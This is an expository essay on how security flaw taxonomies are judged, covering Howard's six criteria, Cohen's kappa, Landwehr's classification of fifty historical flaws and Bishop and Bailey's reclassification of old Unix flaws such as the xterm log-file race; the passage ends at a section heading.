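# Criteria for security flaw taxonomies and why classification schemes fall short of them

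## What a security flaw taxonomy is and what was asked of it

A security flaw taxonomy sorts the weaknesses of computer systems into classes. Researchers in the United States built the early ones in the 1970s, when they began to search operating systems systematically for security errors. By the 1990s, several of them had also written that a good taxonomy should have classes that do not overlap, include a class for every flaw, and lead different people to classify the same flaw the same way. But real flaws kept fitting several classes at once, and the taxonomies' designers often admitted it. The taxonomies of AI failures that appeared in 2025 and 2026 have faced the same demands and much the same problems.

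### Flaw, attack, incident, taxonomy

Suppose an online shop shows each customer's invoice at a web address ending in a number. The shop's program checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice is the visitor's own. Anyone with an account can change the number and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. The missing check is the flaw. A person who uses it to read a stranger's invoice has carried out an attack. If the same person does this for two thousand numbers over a weekend, from three accounts, and the shop's staff file it all as one case, that case is an incident. When the staff choose "missing permission check" over "unchecked input" from a list of flaw types, they are using a taxonomy.

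*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) defines a flaw as any part of a program that can cause the system to violate its security requirements. Those requirements differ from system to system. In the paper's example, letting users install their own programs looks like a flaw in an air traffic control system, but forbidding it on a personal computer would be absurd. So two people can disagree about whether something belongs in a taxonomy before either has tried to classify it. "Vulnerability" means nearly the same thing as "flaw", and the two words can be used interchangeably. *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system that allows unauthorized action.

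The meaning of "attack" has shifted more. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, used it for a single attempt at unauthorized access or use, whether or not the attempt succeeded. A year later Howard and Longstaff defined it as a series of steps that an attacker takes to achieve an unauthorized result. The weekend at the online shop contains two thousand attacks under the first definition, but might contain two thousand, three or one under the second, depending on what counts as the result. Howard and Longstaff define an incident as a group of one or more attacks distinguished from others by its attackers, methods, objectives, sites and timing. For AI systems, "incident" needs a broader meaning that includes a harmful behaviour, or several related ones, that somebody records as a single event even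 though nobody attacked anything.

A taxonomy, in the broad sense, is a classification scheme that states its classes and the relations between them. The model is biological classification, where a kingdom contains phyla, a phylum contains classes, and so on down to species. Howard and Longstaff, following an IEEE dictionary, define a taxonomy as a scheme that "partitions a body of knowledge" and defines how the pieces relate. Some writers, such as Bishop and Bailey (1996) in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, reserve the word for schemes that give each item exactly one place.

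### What people wanted the schemes for

The oldest use of a taxonomy was to find more flaws of a kind that analysts had already met. Security work on the early operating systems followed what Landwehr and colleagues call "penetrate and patch", in which analysts broke in, repaired the hole, and broke in again somewhere else. Some repairs opened new holes. The better-organised teams used a method from the early 1970s. They learned how the system worked, guessed where flaws might lie, tested the guesses, and generalised from the confirmed flaws to guide the next round. A class of flaws is a written form of such a generalisation. In the mid-1970s the Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California pursued this idea by recording more than a hundred errors from six operating systems and trying to reduce them to abstract patterns. According to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a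 later taxonomy of coding errors, the patterns were meant to let anyone discover errors, with or without knowledge of computer security. The attempt failed because the procedure for turning errors into patterns left gaps and nobody managed to automate the search properly. The project never published its collection of errors.

A second team from the same years, the RISOS project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratories, sorted operating system flaws into seven categories. In their introduction to its 1976 report, Dennis Branstad and Theodore Linden of the National Bureau of Standards hoped the report would make the same security flaw less likely to recur in different systems. Preventing flaws in this way requires less of a taxonomy than automatic search does. A designer who has read that several systems failed because they checked a value and then let it change before using it can look for the same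 mistake in a new design.

A taxonomy was also expected to support counting. Bishop and Bailey argued that it would let people determine how many instances of a larger class they knew of, which would help them decide where to put effort. Landwehr and colleagues had explained how such counts might guide spending. If most flaws turn out to be accidents, more code review and testing should reduce them. If somebody planted most of the serious ones on purpose, review will help much less, and it may be better to hire more trustworthy programmers and buy virus detection. Howard wanted counts of attacks for similar reasons: to learn which methods intruders used most, to frame policy recommendations, and to judge whether measures such as law enforcement were having any effect. He also quotes another use from Edward Amoroso's textbook *Fundamentals of Computer Security Technology* (1994), in which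 an evaluator compares the categories of attack with the details of a particular system to see how well it would resist them.

These jobs require different things from a scheme. A designer can work through a list of past mistakes even if one appears under two headings, and the repetition may help. Much of the pressure for classes that do not overlap comes from counting, because overlap makes totals harder to interpret. If a team sorts 50 flaws and reports 40 under "unchecked input" and 30 under "missing permission check", at least 20 flaws are in both classes, and the totals alone do not show how many flaws a campaign against unchecked input would eliminate.

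### The six characteristics

Howard listed six characteristics that the categories of a taxonomy should have:

1. mutually exclusive: the categories do not overlap, so placing an item in one rules out the others;
2. exhaustive: taken together, the categories include every possibility;
3. unambiguous: the categories are clear and precise enough that nobody is in doubt about the right one;
4. repeatable: repeated classification gives the same result, whoever does it;
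5. accepted: the categories are logical and intuitive, so that they could win general approval;
6. useful: the categories can yield insight into the field.

Howard credits the list to page 34 of Amoroso's book but doesn't use quotation marks, so it is safest to read the explanation beside each characteristic as Howard's phrasing of Amoroso's idea. Howard and Longstaff repeat the list almost word for word in 1998 and cite the same page, but they introduce it by saying that their own experience had pointed to these characteristics.

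Neither text requires a taxonomy to meet all six criteria. Howard calls a taxonomy an approximation of reality and expects even a satisfactory one to fall short on some of them, especially when the data are imprecise and uncertain, as his own incident records were. Landwehr and colleagues, who published in the same year as Amoroso, tried to make their subdivisions exclusive and exhaustive only "where feasible", and added that often, especially at the finer levels, it was not. Bishop and Bailey's definition of a taxonomy requires a unique place for each item. Ivan Krsul set his own criteria in a 1998 dissertation on software vulnerabilities, as did Lough in *A Taxonomy of Computer Attacks with Applications to Wireless Networks* (2001), which appeared too late to influence the schemes of the 1990s. Howard and Longstaff fault the scheme of Landwehr and colleagues for overlapping classes, which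 holds it to a standard that its designers had already declined to adopt. The criticism may still be right about how well the scheme works for classifying attacks.

Two of the six are conditions on sets. Write U for the set of all the items to be sorted and C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ for the classes, each a subset of U. The classes are mutually exclusive when no two of them intersect:

Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

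They are exhaustive when their union is everything:

C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ = U.

Both conditions matter for counting because, when they hold, every item belongs to exactly one class and the class sizes add up to the number of items. The conditions are independent, since a list of types can cover every item but overlap heavily, or have no overlap but leave out many items.

The notation obscures the difficulty of defining what U contains. A scheme may cover every flaw in the collection its designers used to build it and still have no place for the next one discovered. Howard takes the criterion to mean covering "all possibilities", but no collection can establish that a scheme does this. He quotes Fred Cohen, who thought a complete list of the things that can go wrong with information systems was impossible because the number of different problems is potentially infinite.

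What counts as one member of U is just as unsettled. Howard objects to the popular lists of attack terms because the terms overlap: a virus (a program that copies itself into other programs) may carry a logic bomb (code that does its damage when some condition is met). He also objects that attackers combine methods, so one real attack would fall into several classes even if the terms were distinct. Better definitions can fix the overlap between terms, but classifying combined attacks requires a rule for splitting them into parts first.

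### Clear definitions and matching results

It helps to distinguish unambiguity from repeatability, although they seem similar and Howard explains both with the phrase "regardless of who is classifying". Unambiguity is a property of the definitions, so a reader can judge it, at least provisionally, by looking for cases where the right class is in doubt. Judging repeatability requires results to compare, which means having several people classify the same items or one person classify them twice.

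Either can hold without the other. Suppose one class holds flaws introduced during design, and another holds flaws introduced while programmers were writing the code. Most people would find these definitions clear. But someone with the online shop's design documents can see that the designers asked for a permission check, and so files the missing check as a coding error, while a colleague without the documents guesses that the designers forgot it and files it as a design flaw. The results differ because the two people had different information. Howard's warning about imprecise data applies here. Now suppose the scheme offers "unchecked input" and "missing permission check" and has no rule for choosing between them. The invoice flaw fits both, since the number in the address is an input that the program failed to check. If everyone in the office learned from the same supervisor, who always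 files such cases under permissions, they will all agree, but an outsider with only the written definitions will not be able to reproduce their work.

As Howard words it, repeatability is all or nothing. In practice people agree on some items and disagree on others, so it needs a measure. The obvious one is the share of items on which two classifiers agree, but some agreement comes from luck, and the amount of luck depends on how common each class is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen (no connection with Fred Cohen's lists of attacks). With pₒ for the share of items on which the two people agree, and pₑ for the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each class,

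κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative when two people agree less often than expected by chance.

Suppose two people sort 100 flaws into two classes, A and B, and agree on 90 of them, so that pₒ is 0.9. If each put 50 flaws in A and 50 in B, they would agree by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If instead each put 90 in A and 10 in B, the probability of chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.9 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

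| How each person split the 100 flaws | Both chose A | Both chose B | They disagreed | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in A, 50 in B | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 90 in A, 10 in B | 85 | 5 | 10 | 82 | 0.44 |

The middle columns show why the lopsided case deserves the lower figure. Each person assigned ten flaws to type B, but only five were the same flaws. Type B is the rare class and may well be the one that matters. The 90 per cent agreement comes mostly from a large class that both would have used for most flaws anyway. A raw percentage is therefore not very informative without the class sizes, and kappas from collections with very different mixes of flaws are not directly comparable. Kappa also measures only whether the two people match, so people who make the same mistakes would score well.

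### Passing the tests with an empty scheme

A worthless taxonomy can satisfy exclusiveness, exhaustiveness, unambiguity and repeatability. Suppose a taxonomy has a single class called "flaw". The class covers every flaw and has no other class to overlap with, so everyone will put each flaw in the same place every time, without any doubt. But the classification tells them nothing new about the flaw. Kappa is undefined in this case, because observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

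At the opposite extreme, a taxonomy that puts each flaw in its own class also passes all four tests, provided people can recognise the same flaw when they see it again, but it groups nothing. Requiring a moderate number of classes does not help either. Sorting flaws by the last digit of the year they were reported gives ten disjoint, repeatable classes that would help nobody repair a program. Only usefulness rules out such schemes, so the other four criteria constrain a designer only in combination with it. The hard task is to find classes that help with some piece of work and still do not overlap.

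Howard and Longstaff come close to this argument twice. They first consider schemes that sort attacks by result into corruption, leakage and denial of service. They grant that many individual attacks fit exactly one of these categories, but object that so few categories give limited information or insight. They then consider a longer list of eight categories that Peter Neumann and Donald Parker drew from recorded cases of computer misuse. They say a carefully constructed list of this kind could be exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous and repeatable, and still not be sufficient. They cite Amoroso, who found the eight types less intuitive and harder to remember than three simple ones, but also hard to dispute, because they came from real events. Acceptance and usefulness conflict in this example, since the short list is easy to accept but gives little information.

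A milder form of the empty scheme turns up in serious taxonomies, as the class called "other". For any set of classes, however patchy, a designer can add one more and define it as whatever the rest leave out:

C_other = U \ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ).

Adding an "other" class for everything outside the named classes makes any scheme exhaustive, even for flaws discovered later, and the new class does not overlap the existing ones. Exhaustiveness alone is therefore no evidence that the designers understood their field. Placing a flaw in "other" tells an analyst only that it fits none of the named classes, and two flaws placed there may have nothing else in common. It is more useful to check how much of the collection ends up in "other". When Landwehr and colleagues sorted their fifty flaws by origin, nine went into two classes with "other" in their names. Howard and Longstaff conclude from the "other"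 categories in that scheme that it may not be exhaustive. Strictly, those categories make it exhaustive, though the named classes alone do not cover everything.

A large "other" class also makes agreement look better than it is. If A in the lopsided case above is "other" and B is the only class with a real definition, two people agree on 90 of the 100 flaws, but for 85 of those they agree only that B's definition does not fit.

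Of the six criteria, usefulness depends most on who is using the taxonomy. Landwehr and colleagues call a taxonomy a theory of the things it sorts, which its builders must organise around the questions they want to answer. They wanted to know how and when a flaw got into a system, and where in the system it sits. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* set out to identify which kinds of flaw were worth the effort of building automatic analysis tools for. Some earlier schemes sorted flaws by characteristics that didn't help with that purpose and the rest were out of date, so it proposed a new one.

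## Landwehr's fifty flaws, sorted by origin, time and place

Landwehr and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington classified each of fifty flaws three times, by origin, time and place. All fifty came from published accounts, partly because the researchers did not want to give attackers anything new. They kept a case only if the description made the threat clear and the possible damage was more than superficial. Fourteen cases come from Unix, thirteen from IBM mainframes, nine from Multics (the older time-sharing system that inspired Unix), eight from personal computers and six from other machines. The researchers warn that this is not a random sample.

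The password flaw in TENEX, an operating system for a 1970s research computer, shows how the sorting worked. TENEX protected files with passwords. It compared a user's guess with the right password one character at a time, stopped at the first mistake, and read the guess from wherever in memory the user had put it. TENEX divided memory into pages, and trying to read a page that was not in main memory caused a "page fault". Users could see how many page faults they had caused. To test a character, a user could place it at the end of one page and make sure the next page was not in main memory. The page-fault count then rose only if the character was right, because only then did TENEX try to read the next one. For a password of N characters from an alphabet of m, this cuts the search from mᴺ guesses to at most N × m. For eight lower-case letters, that is 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

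Landwehr and colleagues gave this flaw the origin "covert storage channel", the time "source code" and the place "identification/authentication". A covert channel is a path that can carry information although the system's designers never intended it to. In the same entry, they say the flaw could also count as a domain error, a hole in the boundary between protected parts of a system.

### The counts

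The origin classes form a tree that first separates intentional flaws from inadvertent ones, then divides the intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious. The inadvertent classes are based mainly on the RISOS and Protection Analysis lists of the 1970s.

| Origin | Class | What it covers | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional, malicious | Trojan horse | A program that poses as useful and abuses its user's rights | 2 |
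| | Virus | A Trojan horse that copies itself into other programs | 7 |
| | Trapdoor | Hidden code that lets in anyone who knows a special input | 0 (2 secondary) |
| | Time or logic bomb | Code that lies dormant until a set time or event | 1 |
| Intentional, non-malicious | Covert storage channel | One program signals to another through stored bits | 1 |
| | Covert timing channel | One program signals to another through the timing of events | 2 |
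| | Other | Deliberate features that weaken security | 5 |
| Inadvertent | Validation error | Missing or misplaced checks on what a program receives | 10 |
| | Domain error | Leaks across the boundary between protected areas | 7 |
| | Serialization or aliasing error | Something changes after the check and before the use | 2 |
| | Inadequate identification or authentication | Too little checking of who is asking and what they may do | 5 |
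| | Boundary condition violation | No check on a limit, such as the size of a table | 4 |
| | Other logic error | Remaining exploitable bugs | 4 |

Of the fifty flaws, 18 are intentional, ten of them malicious, and 32 are inadvertent. By time, 22 flaws entered during requirements, specification or design, 15 in source code, one in object code (the machine-readable form of a program), three during maintenance and nine during operation. By place, 35 are in the operating system, 11 in shared support software such as mail programs and compilers, three in hardware and one in an application.

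The origin and time axes overlap more than their separate totals show. All nine flaws from the operation phase are malicious, and the tenth malicious flaw is the only one from object code. So for malicious flaws, the time axis adds almost nothing to the origin axis.

### Flaws that nobody quite intended

No flaw has trapdoor as its primary class. Two have it as a secondary class, for different reasons. One is case U1, the compiler that Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described in a 1984 lecture. A virus in the compiler copies itself into every new version of the compiler. Whenever the compiler processes the login program, the virus adds a trapdoor that accepts a special password. Landwehr and colleagues classify the case by its virus and say that the trapdoor could be counted separately. The case contains two flaws, and splitting it would remove the difficulty of classifying it.

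Splitting would not help with U10, because its class depends on someone's intent, which the program's code does not record. Many Unix systems shipped with a debugging option switched on in the mail program sendmail. A stranger could connect to it, address a message to a set of commands instead of a mailbox, and have the machine run them. Landwehr and colleagues file this under "other" non-malicious flaws, with a question mark, and say it would be a malicious trapdoor if somebody left the option on deliberately. They mention some evidence that the flaw returned after being noticed and removed at least once.

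Five more entries in the paper's appendix name an alternative origin. In all five, one origin is intentional and the other inadvertent. The researchers had said that categories often fail to separate flaws cleanly, especially at the finer levels, but in these entries the top-level categories fail to do so.

In case U3, the Unix command mkdir created a directory in two steps, first making it under the superuser's ownership and then transferring it to the user. Between the steps, a user could delete the new directory and replace it with a link to the system's password file, and the second step would then give the user ownership of that file. Landwehr and colleagues call the flaw intentional because the developer "probably realized" that the two steps should be indivisible but had no means of making them so. They add that it might also be a serialization error. The code doesn't show which is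 right, because a developer who had never thought about the problem would have written it the same way.

According to *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, Taimur Aslam, who built a later scheme, objected to the split between malicious and non-malicious flaws because it requires judging the programmer's motives, which can be hard to determine. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* defends the split because intent affects which detection methods work. One tool, for example, looked for user-supplied numbers that a program never checked against a limit. It found many accidental flaws, but a saboteur could defeat it by adding a check against a useless limit. That is a good reason to separate sabotage from accident, but it does little to justify the split for mkdir, where the developer would have left the same gap for a tool to find whether or not they knew about it.

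Covert channels fit awkwardly in the intentional branch, since by definition nobody puts them there on purpose. Landwehr and colleagues concede that these channels should perhaps count as inadvertent, but classify them as intentional because they often arise from sharing that the designers wanted. For instance, the designers of a secure version of an IBM system had several virtual machines take turns on one processor, which unintentionally let one machine signal to another by using up its turn or giving it up at once. Earlier in the paper, the researchers describe a Trojan horse that leaks secrets through a covert channel and say that the channel probably entered the system inadvertently.

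Moving the three covert channels, mkdir and one other doubtful case to the inadvertent branch would shrink the intentional branch from 18 flaws to 13. Moving the two doubtful inadvertent flaws to the intentional branch instead would increase it to 20. The malicious total matters most for choosing between more code review and more careful hiring, and on this evidence it depends little on how one resolves the doubtful cases. It is 10, or 11 if someone left the sendmail option in deliberately.

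### The same facts in different classes

Landwehr and colleagues write that authentication flaws could perhaps be counted as validation flaws, since some routine is failing to validate a user's authority. They keep a separate class because they had seen so many cases of that failure. But their description of validation errors includes a program's failure to check the access permissions on a file, so the two definitions overlap.

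Two flaws in the appendix show how the categories overlap. An early Unix printing command could delete a file after queuing it, but did not properly check that the user had the right to delete it. The researchers classify this as an authentication flaw. IBM's MVS system let users reserve files for exclusive use without checking that they had access, so anyone could lock other people out. The researchers attribute this to a missing permission check too, but classify it as a validation error, with a question mark.

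The hardest choice on the time axis is between specification and source code, and there is a written rule for it. If the code meets the specification, the flaw belongs to the specification. If the flaw shows in the code and nobody can confirm that the code matches the specification, it belongs to source code. Landwehr and colleagues warn that some of these assignments are difficult, and they did not always follow the rule. Uux, a Unix program for running commands on another machine, was supposed to check each command against a permitted list, but it did not recognise every symbol that separates commands, so an intruder could hide a forbidden command behind a permitted one. They say this "seems simply to be an error in the implementation", yet they date it to requirements or design, with a question mark, because they had no specification to examine. They date the MVS flaw the same way for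 the same reason. They also lacked the design information for a flaw in the Michigan Terminal System, but they dated that one to source code.

Six of the 22 flaws in the design class have a question mark on their time of introduction. If all six were introduced during coding, the source code class would be larger than the design class, with 21 flaws to 16. Across the whole appendix, 14 of the 50 cases have at least one question mark. Seven are on origin, eight on time and three on place, and some cases have two. These counts leave out alternative placements that have no question mark.

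The overlap between serialization and validation errors caused less trouble. Some flaws let an attacker change a value after the system has checked it and before the system uses it. Landwehr and colleagues say that many of these are serialization errors, but that some may be validation errors if no separate activity runs at the same time. In IBM's OS/360, a background job reading a tape could replace a file name while the system was checking the password for the original file, so they call this a serialization error. In the Michigan system, a routine's own output could overwrite parameters that the routine had already checked. They call this a validation error because no second activity was needed. Someone else could reproduce both decisions from the written text.

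### One breach, several causes

A Unix mail flaw (U5) raises a different problem. Unix lets the owner of a program mark it "setuid" so that it runs with the owner's privileges no matter who starts it. On many systems, any user could write to the directory that held everyone's mail. An attacker could delete the superuser's mail file, substitute a copy of the command interpreter marked setuid, and send the superuser a message. The mail program would add the message to the file and make the superuser its owner, but leave the setuid mark in place. Anyone could then run the file to get a command interpreter with complete control of the machine.

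Landwehr and colleagues see several possible causes. The mail program should have removed the mark, the directory should probably not have been open to everyone, and the system function that changes a file's owner could have cleared the mark. They classify the origin as an authentication flaw because the programmer failed to check the file's permissions against the requester's identity, and they date it to the writing of the source code. They give the place as system initialization because the directory had the wrong permissions. So the origin and time describe the mail program, but the place describes the directory. Each label makes sense separately, but together they wrongly describe an authentication mistake in the code that starts up the system.

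Landwehr and colleagues wanted people to read the axes together, so they proposed plots that cross two axes and draw a larger circle where more flaws coincide. If their sample were representative, they say, the large circles might suggest paying more attention to domain boundaries and parameter checks early in development. The main support for that would be ten domain and validation flaws that they date to requirements or design. They put a question mark on the origin or time of six of these. They decline to draw the conclusion, chiefly because they chose the cases by hand. But a random sample, sorted the same way, would not remove the uncertainty about origin and time.

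### The case for a scheme that doesn't partition

Landwehr and colleagues would have a reasonable answer to much of this. They call a taxonomy a theory because somebody has to decide what to record about each item and which differences matter, and the right decisions depend on the questions the taxonomy is meant to answer. On their place axis, for example, they divided the operating system into process management, file management and so on, rather than by security functions such as access checking and separating users, because these classes correspond to the way programmers lay out the code. The choice makes sense for a reviewer, who can more easily identify all the process management code than all the access control code, which is often scattered.

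Landwehr and colleagues also observe that breaches, like accidents, typically have several causes. If so, a scheme that allows only one class per flaw has to discard some causes, and labels for origin, time and place, with a note about the alternatives, keep more of them. Someone designing a new mail program learns more from reading that three separate precautions would each have helped than from a single correct label. Landwehr and colleagues make a similar point when they call an unpopulated taxonomy uninformative and rate the fifty case histories as highly as the classes. They also caution readers against drawing strong conclusions from the distribution of a small number of flaws.

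This defence works very well for a designer reading the cases, who isn't harmed by a few flaws that fit two categories. It works less well for the researchers' other intended use, in which people with larger and more sensitive collections could sort their own flaws by the scheme and see where to concentrate their efforts. That use requires different people to classify the same flaw the same way, and the paper reports no test of whether they would. The permission checks and the design dates suggest that even one team had trouble classifying flaws consistently.

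### Howard and Longstaff's objections

Howard and Longstaff reviewed the scheme in 1998, before presenting their own. They call it perhaps the most ambitious of its type, but object that it uses terms with no accepted definitions, such as "virus", "trapdoor" and "logic bomb", that it has "other" categories, and that actual attacks fall into several of its classes at once. They also find its basic logic unintuitive and the connections between its categories limited, so they consider it "primarily a sophisticated list" of little use for classifying attacks.

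Landwehr and colleagues define their terms, though they admit that people disagree about them. A scheme can be clear without the whole field's agreement, but these definitions overlap. Six of the seven viruses wait for a date, a delay or a certain number of infections before they do anything except spread, which is close to the definition of a time bomb. The flaw classified as a time bomb is a set of programs that a disgruntled employee wrote to destroy data each month and then copy themselves elsewhere on the disk. "Virus" describes how code spreads and "time bomb" describes when it acts, so one program can be both. This overlap could affect the count of time bombs, but not the count of malicious flaws.

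Four of the five flaws in the non-malicious "other" class could also fit another class. Landwehr and colleagues suggest alternatives for three of them, which are mkdir, the sendmail option, and a privileged add-on program for an IBM system. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the fourth, a Burroughs flaw that let users disguise a file on tape as an approved program, as an example of a domain error. When *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* rebuilt the origin axis in 2005, it dropped nearly all the "other" classes because they were little help to tool designers.

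The objection about attacks is mostly unfair, because Landwehr's scheme was built to sort flaws by how, when and where they arise. Howard and Longstaff themselves say that they leave out vulnerability taxonomies unless these also try to classify attacks. They partly concede the point, since they guess that the scheme's designers would classify only the individual parts of an attack, and they admit that the resulting spread across categories is "difficult, if not impossible, to eliminate". Their own remedy is to separate attacks from incidents.

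The 1994 scheme includes some things that look like attacks. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* reports Howard's argument that the flaw is whatever let a virus in, not the virus itself. Landwehr and colleagues can reply that their definition of a flaw includes code that somebody planted in a program, so an infected program fits it. They also decide that a personal computer with no security policy can have a flaw, since its owner at least expects new commercial software not to delete every file.

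When they introduce the personal computer cases, however, Landwehr and his coauthors identify one fundamental flaw behind all of them. The operating system, the applications and the user's own programs share a single protection domain, so any program can alter any other. On that account, the eight cases are programs that exploit one design flaw. They say it is unclear which technical flaw, if any, the employee's time bomb involved. The only other case among the ten malicious flaws is Thompson's compiler, and they note that nobody has revealed whether anyone ever installed it.

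This objection is more serious than the complaint about attacks, because it applies to a question that Landwehr and colleagues chose themselves. They wanted to know whether people mostly plant serious flaws or introduce them by accident. The number of planted flaws could be ten in fifty or close to none, depending on whether planted code counts as a flaw or as the use of one. Choosing a purpose first doesn't settle that, since either definition could serve the same purpose. People who hunt for flaws have still built on the scheme. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* kept its division by intent but removed the Trojan horses and viruses. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weakness types, lists the 1994 paper among the catalogue's sources.

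## Two Unix flaws that fit several classes at once

Landwehr and his colleagues accepted that a flaw could have two possible classes, since they valued the case histories as much as the classes. Two years later, Bishop and Bailey set a much stricter standard and tested earlier schemes against it. They used three schemes to classify two well-known Unix flaws, one in the terminal program xterm and the other in the small network service fingerd. Each flaw fit more than one class in every scheme.

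### One flaw, one list of answers

The definition that Bishop and Bailey use starts from a vulnerable state, meaning a configuration of the system from which permitted actions can lead to a forbidden one. The classifier puts the state through a sequence of decision procedures, each of them a fixed question or series of questions with a definite answer. The answers, in order, form a tuple, and each vulnerable state must receive exactly one. If d₁, d₂, …, dₙ are the procedures and v is a vulnerable state, its place in the taxonomy is

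T(v) = (d₁(v), d₂(v), …, dₙ(v)).

Many states can share a tuple, but no state can have two. The model is biology again. Bishop and Bailey write that six answers, from kingdom down to genus, identify a species. (They stop one rank short, since lions and tigers share all six.)

Because the definition requires exactly one tuple, the classes must be both exhaustive and mutually exclusive. The decision procedures are meant to make the classes unambiguous and the results repeatable. The definition doesn't require usefulness, but Bishop and Bailey want a taxonomy to provide a historical record from which designers can anticipate flaws, descriptions that help people detect flaws, common characteristics that help people prevent them, and enough detail for a security monitor to notice someone exploiting one.

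Few existing schemes meet this standard. Bishop and Bailey count among the failures a scheme that Bishop had proposed a year earlier in *A Taxonomy of UNIX System and Network Vulnerabilities* (1995).

### The three schemes

The oldest scheme in the test is the RISOS list of 1976, which has seven classes:

1. incomplete parameter validation: a privileged routine does not fully check what a caller passes to it;
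2. inconsistent parameter validation: several routines check the same thing by different rules;
3. implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data: information leaks between users, as in the TENEX password flaw;
4. asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization: a value can change between the check and the use;
5. inadequate identification, authentication or authorization: the system does not establish who is asking, what they may do, or which resource it is dealing with;
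6. violable prohibition or limit: the system does not enforce one of its own limits;
7. exploitable logic error: other bugs, such as performing a forbidden action and only then reporting the error.

These classes overlap even in simple cases. Bishop's *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, a later paper that repeats part of the test, describes a hypothetical program that passes the kernel an address in the kernel's own memory, and the kernel then changes the data there. This flaw fits class 1 because the kernel failed to check the address, and class 6 because the program reached memory outside its bounds.

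The second scheme comes from the Protection Analysis project, whose final report of 1978 had four groups of errors: domain, validation, naming and serialization. Bishop and Bailey used a rearrangement by Peter Neumann, which has nine classes under four headings:

- 1, improper protection
  - 1a, improper choice of initial protection domain: wrong privileges from the start
  - 1b, improper isolation of implementation detail: users can get underneath an abstraction, for instance by writing straight to the disk instead of to files
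  - 1c, improper change: something changes unexpectedly, typically between check and use
  - 1d, improper naming: two objects share a name
  - 1e, improper deallocation or deletion: old data stay readable, or a session does not end properly
- 2, improper validation: missing checks on conditions and parameters
- 3, improper synchronization
  - 3a, improper indivisibility: something interrupts steps that should happen as one
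  - 3b, improper sequencing: steps happen in the wrong order
- 4, improper choice of operand or operation: a program uses the wrong function or the wrong data

The third is the scheme that Aslam, in *A Taxonomy of Security Faults in the Unix Operating System*, wrote as a master's thesis at Purdue University in 1995. Aslam was building a database of vulnerabilities and needed categories that did not overlap, so that people could query it. He thought the RISOS and Protection Analysis classes too broad for specific queries. He also objected that the RISOS researchers had not clearly stated their criteria, so that one fault could land in several classes. He collected Unix faults from the advisories of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), from a security mailing list and from the literature, and grouped them by the coding or operating mistake behind each one:

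- 1, operational fault
  - 1a, an object installed with incorrect permissions
  - 1b, a utility installed in the wrong place
  - 1c, a utility installed with incorrect setup parameters
- 2, environment fault: modules that each work correctly fail together, or fail in a particular environment
- 3, coding fault
  - 3a, condition validation error, with five subclasses, among them access rights validation (3a4) and boundary condition (3a5)
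  - 3b, synchronization error, either inadequate serialization (3b1) or a race condition (3b2)

A race condition is an error whose effect depends on which of two activities happens first. The standard example is changing a value between its check and its use, which these schemes classify differently. RISOS has a class for it. Aslam thought it could count as a validation error under the scheme in the Protection Analysis project's final report, but Neumann, working from the same project, put it under improper protection. Aslam's own scheme classifies it as a synchronization error.

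### A log file that changes between two steps

The program xterm gives a Unix user a text window. In the 1990s it had to run with the privileges of the superuser, who can write to any file. It could also log everything the user typed and saw to a file the user chose. If that file already existed, xterm had to make sure that the user was allowed to write to it. Trying to open the file would not show this, because the attempt always succeeds for the superuser. So xterm first called a function that checks the user's own permission for a file name, and then opened the file of that name.

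The operating system looks up the log file's name once when xterm checks the file and again when xterm opens it. An attacker can name a harmless file, wait until xterm has checked it, and then replace it with a link of the same name that points to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file and appends a log containing whatever the attacker types.

The attack doesn't require quick reactions. Aslam, Krsul and Spafford (1996) print a five-command recipe for it in *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults*. The attacker first gives xterm a named pipe as its log file. A named pipe is a special file that makes a program wait until another program opens the other end. While xterm waits, the attacker swaps the file and then opens the other end of the pipe.

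Bishop and Bailey classified this flaw several times, varying the point of view and the level of abstraction. They described it from the point of view of xterm, the attacker's program, or the operating system that both use. The level of abstraction is how far the description is from the code.

| Level | Point of view | Protection Analysis | RISOS | Aslam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | xterm | 1c, improper change | 4, asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | 3a4, access rights validation |
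| Implementation | Attacker's program | 1e, improper deallocation or deletion | 7, exploitable logic error, and 6, violable prohibition or limit | 1a, object installed with incorrect permissions |
| Implementation | Operating system | 3a, improper indivisibility | 2, inconsistent parameter validation | 3b1, inadequate serialization |
| Directory as a single object | Operating system | 3b, improper sequencing | 4, from every point of view | none |
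| Highest | Attacker's program | 1a, improper choice of initial protection domain | 5, inadequate identification, authentication or authorization | none |

The xterm flaw looks different from each point of view. From xterm's side, the file name came to refer to a different file between two steps. From the attacker's side, one program could delete a file that another was about to use. From the operating system's side, other activity came between two steps that should have run as one.

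At the next level, the classifier treats the directory as a single object, so creating or deleting a file counts as writing to the directory, and checking or opening a file counts as reading it. The attack is then a write in the middle of a read, which is a sequencing error. At the highest level, the flaw is a wrong choice of privileges, because the attacker could write to the directory holding the log file at all. That classification is hard to defend at levels closer to the code, because Unix users need to be able to create and delete files in their own directories. Aslam's column is empty at the upper levels because his scheme covers only implementation faults.

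### A name that is too long

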